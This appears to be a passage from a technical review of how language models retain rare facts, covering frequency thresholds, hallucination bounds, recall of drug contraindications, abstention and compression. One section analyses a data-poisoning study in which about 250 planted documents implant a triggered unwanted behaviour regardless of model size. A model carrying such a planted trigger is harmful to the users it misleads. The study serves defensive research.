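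This picture may also explain the form of the threshold rule. Suppose that web text is a long list of patterns and facts, ordered by frequency, and that a model fills its capacity from the top of the list. The best use of extra capacity is then to store the most common item that did not fit, so a new fact has to be more frequent than that item to be stored. If the item at position k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1) and the model stores the first M items, the loss from the remaining items falls as 1/M^α, which is the scaling law. The frequency at position M falls as 1/M^(α+1), which is the threshold rule.

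*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) writes the competition as an inequality. Let Θ be the general structure of language, K the arbitrary facts and W the model's weights. Then

I(K; W) ≤ I(Θ, K; W) − I(Θ; W).

The information the weights hold about arbitrary facts is at most the total they hold about facts and structure together, minus what they hold about structure. This limit does not determine how much goes to structure, but the paper argues that structure gets capacity first because learning frequent patterns reduces the loss most.

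The order is visible in individual models. *LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool, shows what a model would predict at successive points in its training. In one example run of 143,000 steps, the model first completed a line of code correctly at step 1,000, then idioms at step 2,000 and grammatical agreement at step 3,000. Two facts, whose answers were Tokyo and Washington, came at steps 8,000 and 32,000. Models with 14 and 70 million parameters never ranked Paris first as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a model with 160 million did at step 32,000. These prompts are few and hand-picked, so they illustrate the order but do not test it.

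### How features share a layer

The threshold rule treats capacity as a supply of interchangeable bits, but inside a network the scarce resource is often the number of dimensions in a layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of the layer's activity. A layer with D dimensions can hold only D mutually perpendicular directions. Networks can represent more features than that through superposition, in which the directions overlap and the features interfere with each other.

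Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies. If wᵢ is the vector for feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures the feature's own strength, and the denominator adds its overlap with the others. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and a feature that the layer leaves out has capacity 0. Two features of equal strength that point in opposite directions along one line have a capacity of 1/2 each. Three that point 120 degrees apart in a plane have 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than D.

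The capacity allocation with the lowest loss follows a rule much like the one for facts. Each feature gets more capacity until the reduction in loss per unit of added capacity falls to a threshold, λ, which is the same for all features. A feature gets a full dimension if the reduction is still above λ when it reaches that size, and no capacity if the reduction is below λ from the start. The features in between share dimensions.

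Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a small network that learns a weighted sum of squared inputs. Let vᵢ be the importance of feature i, and let k be the kurtosis of the inputs, which is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. For k above 3, the network ignores features with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1) and gives a full dimension to those with vᵢ above λ. If k is 21, for example, features with importance between λ/10 and λ share dimensions. If k is 3 or less, the D most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none.

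Features that are seldom active can share dimensions with little harm, because they rarely interfere with each other. A real network may therefore separate what it keeps from what it drops less sharply than the threshold rule implies, and store some rare content in a weak form that other content disturbs. It is hard to be more exact, because a feature's capacity is a fraction of a dimension and not an amount of information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and notes that this fraction describes only the geometry of the features and sets no limit on the loss. Converting dimensions into bits requires a further assumption about how precisely the network stores each number.

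### Changing the data to change the cut

Developers can choose how often each fact appears in the training data. If a collection of N equally frequent facts makes up a fraction r of the training examples, with one fact per example, each fact appears in r/N of the examples. Gu and colleagues propose two ways to raise this frequency without increasing r.

In subsampling, developers discard a random part of the collection and repeat the rest more often. Suppose that each fact's frequency, r/N, is half the threshold. The model then learns almost nothing from the full collection. If developers keep only 40 percent of the facts, each remaining fact becomes 2.5 times as frequent, which puts it above the threshold. The model can learn the remaining facts if it has room for them, so deleting facts increases the number it learns.

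The other method is to restate the facts compactly, for example as a list of name, attribute and value, and add this version to the training data. If the compact version is a third as long, the same number of tokens gives the model three times as many exposures to the facts. The compact version probably works best alongside ordinary prose, because models trained on a fact in only one wording often can't use it to answer questions.

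In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) use the training loss to choose which facts to discard. Their method limits the number of facts in the data and evens out their frequencies. According to the paper's lay summary, developers can use the loss to identify facts that take up space without being learnable, skip them, and put more emphasis on rare facts that the model can learn. On partly artificial data, the method raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity. A 110-million-parameter version of GPT-2 pretrained on Wikipedia with this method memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as under standard training, with no loss of general language ability.

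These results show that ordinary training falls short of the ideal allocation. Ye and colleagues found that whenever the facts contain more information than the model can hold, accuracy drops below what its capacity would allow, and the shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others. One likely reason is that the training loss adds no extra reward for completing a fact. If all facts are equally common, storing half of them completely reduces the loss exactly as much as storing half the bits of every one. But if each fact takes 14 bits, a model that has stored only 7 bits of each must still choose among 128 candidates and would answer almost no questions correctly, while a model that had stored half the facts completely would answer half of them.

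The pruned model also matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had trained on all of Wikipedia, but this is weak evidence about capacity. The larger model was more than ten times the size of the small one and had room for about ten times as many facts, yet it had memorized only about 1.3 times as many as the small model did under standard training. It probably had plenty of room left and needed more exposures to the facts.

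Low-quality data can also reduce the number of facts a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li found a twentyfold drop in useful knowledge when the model saw each useful fact 100 times and the training data had seven tokens of junk (facts too rare to learn) for each useful token. The drop shrank to a factor of 2 when they put a special token at the start of every useful text, which they compare to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with the site's domain name. The model had to learn during training, without being told, that this token marked useful text.

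The label barely changes how often the model sees each fact, so the threshold rule does not explain the label's effect. A more natural explanation is that the label lets the model process useful text and junk differently, so that updates from junk do less damage to what it has learned from useful text. If so, a model can fail to retain a rare fact for reasons other than limited capacity.

### Too few exposures, or too little room?

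A rare fact makes up a small share of the training text, and the model also sees it few times in total. Longer training should be enough to teach the fact if the total number of exposures is what matters, but it should help little if the model is short of room, because the model will also see the competing text more times.

The experiments with biographies contain evidence for both explanations. The 70-million-parameter models recalled almost nothing even after 3,000 exposures, so a shortage of exposures was plainly not the cause. In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiments, however, most of the damage disappeared with longer training. Junk reduced useful knowledge by a factor of 20 after 100 exposures, but by factors of only 3, 1.5 and 1.3 after 300, 600 and 1,000. The two cases probably differ because of the competing text. Storing junk facts that hardly ever recur brings no lasting benefit,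 so useful facts can eventually replace them. Web text contains so many regularities worth learning that it keeps competing for capacity however long training lasts.

Huang and colleagues identify a process that links these two explanations. They begin with a simple network that learns many regression tasks at once. Each task has a frequency π, and each of its features has a strength λ (unrelated to the λ above). They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest values of π × λ. A rare feature therefore survives only if its π × λ exceeds the lowest value among the features the network would otherwise keep, which is the same threshold rule as before but with capacity measured in width instead of bits.

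Huang and colleagues then studied how small networks lose a rare task. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented it in one large batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. A narrow network learned some of the task from each large batch, but updates from common tasks erased this before the next large batch. A wide network had already learned the common tasks well, so they produced only weak updates, and the network could accumulate what it learned about the rare task.

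To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks mixed in. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. Only the larger models learned the rare versions of the tasks. The models learned less when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch. The threshold rule predicts no difference, because it depends only on overall frequency, which was the same in both cases.

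The researchers also measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. In a model with 20 million parameters, the average was 0.10 and similarity varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the average was below 0.0001. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task in the small model but barely affected it in the large one.

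Huang and colleagues stress that the small networks in their simple experiments had enough room to learn any one task on its own, but not enough to keep a rare task while common ones competed for that room. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so a rare fact also has long gaps between exposures, and the two accounts predict that a model will lose much the same facts. The accounts differ on the remedy. If updates from other text erase a fact, developers can sometimes save it by reducing that interference, without making the fact more frequent, and domain labels may work this way. Both of Huang and colleagues' language tasks have an underlying rule, so the results may not fully apply to arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

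### When a fact appears

The threshold rule describes the result of ideal training and leaves out the order in which a model sees its data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that order matters. Researchers predicted that models would memorize late data more often than early data. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods did. Models gradually forget early text unless they see it again, and memorization rises sharply at the end of training.

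Biderman and colleagues report that models memorize new text most readily when they are 10 to 20 percent of the way through training. Models have more unused capacity before that, so unused capacity alone does not explain the pattern. This may be because a model very early in training does not yet represent language well enough to store a passage efficiently.

Much of this evidence concerns word-for-word memorization, but models also gain and lose facts during training. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model gained and lost in each successive period of 20,000 training steps. The model learned and forgot facts throughout, learning the highest percentage in the last period. These changes did not follow the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In *LensLapse*'s examples, a model came to prefer "oxygen" as the completion of "Water is made of hydrogen and" at step 8,000 but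 had lost that preference by the end of training. The 160-million-parameter model that had learned where the Eiffel Tower stands later ranked Paris third.

Frequency probably determines whether a model retains very common or very rare facts. For a fact near the threshold, retention may also depend on when the fact last appeared in training, so frequencies alone are not yet enough to predict exactly what a model will retain. Biderman and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of predicting which specific sequences a large model will memorize from a dataset in a fixed order. Forecasts based on smaller models and on partly trained ones have not been accurate enough.

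### Why equally frequent facts differ

Two facts can appear equally often and still differ in how well models recall them. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) gives the example of two company headquarters. A model may recall Nvidia's more easily than Apple's, because "Apple" appears in many other contexts and is a weaker clue to the answer. The paper calls this property specificity and measures it with mutual information. For a subject s and an answer o, the score is

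I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))],

where P(s) is the share of paragraphs that contain the subject, P(o) the share that contain the answer, and P(s, o) the share that contain both. Suppose that two companies each appear with their headquarters in one paragraph per million, and that each city appears in one per 10,000. If the first company's name appears in one paragraph per 100,000 and the second's in one per 1,000, the first pair scores three times as high.

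The researchers trained models with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They tested these models and a public model with 1.1 billion parameters on 12,468 facts, asking about each fact in 20 wordings. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy each measure explained (R²). The last column uses a version of the score that also accounts for model size.

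| Parameters | Frequency of the pair | Mutual information | Mutual information and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 13 billion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Frequency alone explains about 70 percent of the variation, and specificity adds roughly another 10 to 15 percentage points. The last column is weaker evidence about capacity because each row covers a single model, so the adjustment for size only changes the shape of the fitted curve.

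The effect of specificity may be compatible with the threshold rule. The rule concerns text that expresses a fact, but the researchers counted paragraphs that contain both words, and a common word such as "Apple" may appear in the same paragraph as a city's name by chance. Mutual information may partly correct for this. Alternatively, the model may store the fact, but more common associations interfere with its retrieval. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which models recall as a joint function of model size and topic frequency, cites work by Yin and colleagues on what they call knowledge overshadowing, in which common knowledge suppresses the retrieval of related but rarer facts.

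*Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, covers 21 public models and 3 of the team's own. For models above 1 billion parameters, the combined score explains more than 70 percent of the variation in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that larger models and more data bring diminishing returns, and that there may be a limit to how much knowledge a model can retain from pretraining alone.

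The threshold rule predicts no such limit, since the threshold keeps falling as models grow. Under the formula in the 2025 version, by contrast, the benefit of size levels off. The formula scales the mutual information to a value between 0 and 1 and raises it to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters in billions. A fact with a value of 0.5 scores 0.25 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 10 billion, but no model of any size can score above 0.5 on it. Li's results suggest otherwise, with accuracy on obscure facts still rising among open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement, because a test that is mostly fairly common facts will show little further gain once models have learned most of them.

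## Are rare facts that matter for safety kept?

Language models keep or lose rare safety facts by the same threshold rule as other rare facts. Some of these facts help a model avoid harm, such as an unusual drug interaction or an emergency rule that applies in one town. Others are facts developers would rather the model didn't have, such as technical details that could help someone build a weapon. Rare documents can also teach a model a behaviour, including one that an attacker has planted.

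Rarity does little to keep a model from learning hazardous facts. The threshold frequency for learning a fact falls as models grow, so a larger model can learn details that a smaller one trained on the same text missed. To exclude such a fact, developers have to filter it out of the training data or try to remove it from the model after training. For protective facts, the concern is how many a model fails to learn, and some of the most direct measurements of this come from medicine.

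### Recall of rare medical facts

An indication is a condition that a drug treats, and a contraindication is a condition that makes the drug dangerous. Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, is dangerous for people with myasthenia gravis because it can worsen their muscle weakness. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) measured how often each kind of fact appears in ordinary text. The study took 574 drugs from a medical database called PrimeKG and searched each drug's Wikipedia article and 40 research abstracts for three of its indications and three of its contraindications. These texts included 29 percent of the indications but only 16 percent of the contraindications. Official labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which exist for most of these drugs, included 23 to 24 percent of each.

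The researchers then tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on 600 multiple-choice questions of each sort. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Parameters | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.5 | 22.2 |
| 7 billion | 50.8 | 23.8 |
| 14 billion | 49.8 | 27.2 |

If the models answered at random whenever they lacked a fact, the largest one had retained about 37 percent of the indications and 9 percent of the contraindications. Recalling an answer is harder than choosing one from a list, so these figures probably overstate what the model would recall in ordinary use.

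The difference in text coverage probably explains only part of this gap. Under the measured threshold rule, a model 28 times larger should learn facts about 46 times rarer. If contraindications were half as frequent as indications, a model less than twice the size should catch up. The real difference in frequency may be larger, because nearly every page about a drug says what it treats, and Rayeed and colleagues counted only whether at least one text names the fact. Presentation also seems to matter. Among facts that Wikipedia names, the largest model got 84 percent of the indications right and 40 percent of the contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles state a drug's uses at the start and leave its warnings in long lists. They did not have Qwen2.5's training data, so they could show only a correlation between coverage and accuracy.

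In other medical tests, models' errors also concentrate on rare items. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) traces many errors to uncommon signs and drugs, such as fluprednisolone, and confirms their rarity with counts from the medical literature. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which open models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's signs. That study tested diagnosis, which requires more than recall.

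Much larger models may store most such facts and still fail to produce them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. When it had to answer at once, it recalled 63 percent of the stored rare facts and 85 percent of the stored popular ones. The gap in storage was much wider for a small model such as Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. These were general facts, and a contraindication that few texts mention may be rarer than anything on a little-read Wikipedia page.

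### Why a missing fact seldom leaves silence

A model that lacks a fact has usually still learned the form of the sentence that would state it. It has learned from many examples that "was born on" comes before a date, so it supplies a plausible date. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40 percent accuracy on people who appeared four times in its training data. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. The false profiles were grammatical and looked like the true ones.

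A model could in principle learn which facts it has stored and decline to answer about the rest. Guo and Li calculate how much memory this takes in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They treat the model as a membership test, which checks whether a claim belongs to the set of known facts. Suppose there are u plausible claims, of which n are true, and u is far larger than n. The model accepts every true claim and a share e of the false ones.

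A counting argument gives the cost. Any one setting of the memory accepts about e × u claims, and it works for any set of n facts that lies entirely among them. A random set of n facts does so with probability of about eⁿ. Covering all the possible sets therefore takes at least (1/e)ⁿ settings, and the memory needed is

log₂(1/e) bits per fact.

This comes to 6.6 bits per fact if the model accepts 1 percent of false claims, and 10 bits if it accepts 0.1 percent. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 3.3 bits per fact. At 1 percent, a model would accept between three and four wrong birthdays per person along with the right one, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays. As the number of plausible claims grows, the memory needed to reject all the false ones grows without limit, unless the model rejects every claim.

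The model can also save memory by rejecting some true claims. If it rejects a share m of them, the minimum becomes

(1 − m) log₂[(1 − m)/e] + m log₂[m/(1 − e)] bits per fact.

With 6.6 bits per fact, a model that forgets 10 percent of the facts can reduce e, the share of false claims it accepts as true, from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent.

Guo and Li also consider a model that gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1 and is penalized for errors by the usual logarithmic loss. They prove that the best use of limited memory gives all facts the same high confidence, most false claims a confidence of zero, and the remaining false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. No cutoff can separate these remaining claims from the facts, so under these conditions the model minimizes its loss by being confident in some false claims rather than unsure about doubtful ones.

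To test the theory, researchers trained small transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings. In the model with one parameter per string, some false strings scored as high as the true ones, as the theory predicts. The information in the scores was about 12 percent above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made, and the models stored close to 2 bits per parameter. When they gave the true strings more weight in training, the models recognized them more reliably but accepted many more false ones.

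A repeat of the test used adapters, small sets of new trainable weights, on an existing 2-billion-parameter model. The adapters learned either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real book numbers. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off, and the results were 14 to 22 percent above the minimum. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter.

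The theory depends on the strong assumptions that facts are random, that true claims are rare among plausible ones, and that every claim outside the set of known facts counts as false. The models in the experiments also trained on strings labelled true or false, while ordinary pretraining only involves predicting the next token. Contraindications are partly predictable because related drugs often share them, so a model may be able to infer some that it has not stored.

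### Facts seen but stored poorly

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate errors on facts that a model never saw from errors on facts that it saw but stored too coarsely. They assume N questions, each with K equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to M of them, has B bits for storing those answers, and must always answer. Its error rate is then at least

(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K),

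where δ(r) is the lowest error rate that any method can reach with r bits per seen fact. The first term covers the facts it saw, and the second covers guesses about the others. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. At 1.6 bits the model must get at least 27.5 percent of the seen facts wrong, and at 0.32 bits at least 65 percent.

Low average error can be a poor goal for safety. Suppose a model has 160 bits for 500 such facts. It could store 48 of them exactly and guess the rest, which would give about 93 correct answers. The best possible code spreads the bits over all the facts and gets about 174 right, but every answer is then equally doubtful. A system that gives medical warnings might do better with the 48 facts it can rely on, but spreading the bits gives a lower loss if the loss counts only errors.

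The experiments are weaker evidence about memory than the theorem is. Wang and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on made-up facts with ten possible answers each. With 512 facts, the smallest adapter got 5 percent of its training facts wrong. With 8,192 facts, it got 70 percent wrong, while an adapter with 16 times the rank, and so about 16 times the size, got 11 percent wrong. All the adapters got about 90 percent of unseen facts wrong, the same rate as guessing.

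But these adapters were probably not full. The smallest has roughly 3 million parameters, and 8,192 facts at 3.32 bits each total about 27,000 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per parameter. Guo and Li's adapters held far more. Each fact also had only about 20 exposures, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 to reach 2 bits per parameter. The errors show that a model can be trained on a fact and still fail to store it well, but the cause here is more likely insufficient training than limited capacity.

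Wang and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned 2,048 facts got 5 percent wrong when the question was direct and 20 percent wrong when it was rephrased. A patient is unlikely to describe a condition in the words of a drug label, so tests that use direct questions may overstate how well a model can use a warning.

Rules also take up memory. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide what a model retains into three amounts: information about rules, information about facts that do not follow from the rules, and traces of which examples happened to be in the training set. If the total is C bits, and the rules and traces take up at least C_r and C_t, then a model that recalls all n facts of the second kind must accept a share of false claims of at least

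e = 2^(−(C − C_r − C_t)/n).

Moving 3.3 bits per fact from facts to rules therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on data resembling family trees, in which rules connect the facts. For example, if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, then by one rule Carol is Alice's grandmother. They kept the number of training examples fixed and raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. Adding rules made models of a given size accept more false claims, but the effect was smaller in larger models.

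This fits the idea of a shared budget, but the measure allows another explanation. The researchers set the cutoff low enough to accept every true claim, including those the models had to derive. A single badly learned derived fact could therefore lower the cutoff and let in more false claims, even if the model had stored the basic facts as well as before. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and did not measure the three amounts directly.

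### Unseen facts and tests that reward guessing

Confident errors can also arise in a model with unlimited memory, since it still can't know a birthday that its training text never mentions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. When many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model trained to match the probabilities of real text will still produce dates for the people whose birthdays are missing.

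The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. Later training can undo this calibration by teaching the model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage such answers, because most score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

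The two explanations seem to conflict about whether hallucination is avoidable. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues say that models can avoid it by abstaining when uncertain. Guo and Li find that a model with limited memory can't always tell its facts from false claims. Both groups agree that a model which never answers never hallucinates. They differ over how many correct answers a model must give up to avoid false ones, which depends on how well its confidence separates the two.

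The drug questions suggest that both explanations are partly right. In a harder version of the test, Rayeed and colleagues added a "not enough information" option. Qwen2.5-7B chose it for 51 percent of the contraindication questions. OLMo-2-7B, another open model of about the same size, rarely chose it and got 64 percent of the questions wrong. Neither model got more than a third right, so both lacked most of these facts. The difference in how often they abstained more likely comes from how their developers trained them than from how much they can store.

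### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on planted behaviour that seems to contradict the threshold rule. The experiment used models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The training text included a fixed number of documents that taught the model an unwanted response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The threshold rule is about shares, so one might have expected larger models to need more documents.

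The following calculation, which is this reference's own, shows that the rule allows the result. For a model with P parameters, the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/P^(1+α). The amount of training text in these runs grows in proportion to P. Multiplying the two gives

needed number of documents ∝ P × 1/P^(1+α) = 1/P^α.

The largest model has 21.7 times as many parameters as the smallest. Gu and colleagues' measured exponent gives α = 0.152, so the needed number would fall to 63% of its value for the smallest model. Their predicted exponent gives α = 0.283, so the number would fall to 42%. The experiment shows only that the number is between 100 and 250 at each size, so it could not have detected either decline.

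The experiment does conflict with a much higher α, such as the 0.46 that Huang and colleagues give. With that value, the largest model would need only 24% as many documents as the smallest. If 250 documents were enough for the smallest model, about 60 should have been enough for the largest, but 100 failed.

Another part of the experiment does not fit the threshold rule. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Under the rule, the number of documents a model of fixed size needs should grow in proportion to the text, so it should be four times as high in the longer run as in the shorter one. It can't have grown by more than a factor of 2.5, because 250 documents again sufficed and 100 did not. This suggests that the models needed a certain number of exposures rather than more room. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs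 a certain number of successive updates on such documents, but leave this for further study.

A planted behaviour can also reduce loss far more per stored bit than an equally rare arbitrary fact. Storing a fact of S bits reduces loss by about S bits each time the fact appears. A simple behaviour may take few bits to store, yet improve the prediction of hundreds of tokens in every planted document. A model with limited capacity can therefore retain the behaviour when it would not retain the fact.

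The figure of 250 therefore doesn't show how often a safety fact must appear. Gu and colleagues' smallest models failed to learn biographies even after about 3,000 exposures. The models in the poisoning experiment also had far less training text per parameter than many current models. K2-Horizon's 7B model, for example, has 9 billion parameters in total and trained on about 2,400 tokens per parameter. The number needed may change when a model has to fit much more text into the same parameters.

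### Raising exposure

Models lack some safety facts because each appears too rarely in the training data, not because there are too many to store. Developers can state these facts more often in the training data, and storing them takes little capacity. PrimeKG lists 30,675 contraindications. Identifying one disease among about 12,000 takes 13.6 bits, so the whole list contains at most about 420,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it would fit in about 210,000 parameters, a tiny part of even the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

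The extra text would be modest too. Stating each contraindication 1,000 times, at 20 tokens per statement, would take about 600 million tokens, or 0.003 percent of the 22 trillion used to train K2-Horizon's 7B model. It is uncertain whether 1,000 exposures would be enough among so much other text, and this probably depends on model size and on when the exposures come. Guo and Li's analysis supports further training on such facts after pretraining, which tends to increase how much of the model's memory is used for them.

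Even where extra exposure works, developers have to know in advance which facts matter, and a model keeps stating an old warning after regulators change it. Guo and Li's weighting experiments also suggest that giving more weight only to true claims can make a model accept more false ones, so the added data should probably include plausible false claims for the model to reject.

### Retrieval

Retrieval searches a collection of documents and puts a relevant passage into the model's prompt, so the model does not need to have stored the fact. Rayeed and colleagues tested retrieval with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a passage from Wikipedia or a research abstract named the right condition, accuracy rose by 14 points for contraindications and 11 points for indications. The models could therefore use written warnings at least as well as written benefits.

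The gain disappears when the source leaves out the fact. Replacing the ordinary passage with an extract from the FDA label raised accuracy from 40 to 56 percent on the 135 contraindications the label names, but lowered it by 5 points on the 211 it does not name. The average gain over all 346 questions was only about 3 points. This is partly because PrimeKG often lists a narrow form of a disease where the label gives the general name.

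The search also has to cover the right text. The label's "Contraindications" section named fewer than 3 percent of the contraindications in PrimeKG. Most of the others that the label named were in its warnings and its notes on particular patient groups. Rayeed and colleagues propose a system that first checks whether a question concerns safety, then selects a source and confirms that the passage names the condition, but they tested only the source selection.

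### Reasoning and abstention

Reasoning before answering can help a model recall rare facts it has stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored rare facts by 20 points, compared with 11 points for popular ones. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they could not recall at once, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not stored.

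A model can abstain when asked about facts it still can't recall. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer who chooses models by accuracy would therefore reject the method.

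Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is greater than

L / (1 + L).

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. A wrong answer about a dangerous drug could carry a much higher penalty than one about a footballer's birthday, so the score would reflect the stakes, which the training loss does not. This would work only as far as the model's confidence is reliable, and a higher cutoff is least able to remove errors the model is confident about.

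Abstention also works only if someone asks about the missing fact. A person with myasthenia gravis may ask only for the usual dose of ciprofloxacin. A model that has not retained the fact that the drug is contraindicated in this disease can still be justifiably confident about the dose, so it has no reason to abstain and can answer correctly without adding a warning. The person may then assume that the drug is safe because the model gave no warning.

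## What is lost first when a trained model is compressed?

Compression usually first disrupts a model's ability to recite memorized passages word for word, then its arithmetic and recall of facts. Its ability to use information in the prompt lasts longer. Studies disagree about whether rare facts are lost before common ones, probably in part because researchers choose and score their questions differently. Refusals of harmful requests have no fixed place in this order, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can differ by tens of percentage points in how often they refuse.

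### Shrinking a model and training a small one

When developers train a small model from scratch, training divides its room afresh, roughly by the threshold rule. Quantization and pruning come after that division, and most methods do not repeat it. They work through the model one layer at a time. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, describe the goal of a common pruning method, SparseGPT, as minimizing

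‖WX − W′X‖²,

where W is the layer's original weights, W′ the pruned weights, and X the layer's inputs when the model reads some sample text. The method tries to keep each layer's output the same. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that a goal of this kind gives no signal to preserve trained behaviour such as refusals. It gives none for particular facts either.

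The sample text therefore affects what survives. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B using different sample texts and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The pruned model solved 36.9 percent of the problems when the sample was ordinary web text and 55 percent when it was mathematics and science questions, some of them from GSM8K. Pruning removed half the weights in both cases.

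The number of bits left does not determine how much knowledge a model keeps either. Rounding Allen-Zhu and Li's models to 4 bits per parameter destroyed most of their stored knowledge, although that knowledge took up only about 2 bits per parameter. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits per weight using four methods. The model answered 26 percent of PopQA questions correctly before compression. Afterward, it answered 12.3 percent correctly with the best method and at most 1.9 percent with the other three.

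Even so, pruning a model and training a smaller one both tend to harm its recall of facts before its ability to use information in the prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) compared models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text. On questions answered from memory, the model with 13 billion parameters was more than 5 percent less accurate than the one with 30 billion. When the prompt contained the answer, even a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5 percent of the largest model's accuracy. Pruning had a similar effect.

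### Do rare facts go first?

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) tested four models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on 2,000 short factual questions. They rounded each model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to 4 bits and asked the questions again. At the best setting, each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 44 to 58 right that it had previously missed.

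The researchers judged how widely known a fact was by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question. When compressed, each model lost 43 to 51 percent of the answers that no other model knew. Of the answers that all four knew, three of the models lost 6 to 9 percent, and the smallest lost 19 percent. The difference remained among answers to which a model had given similar probabilities, so low confidence does not explain it. Adding random noise to the activations produced the same pattern, so rare facts seem fragile under any disturbance.

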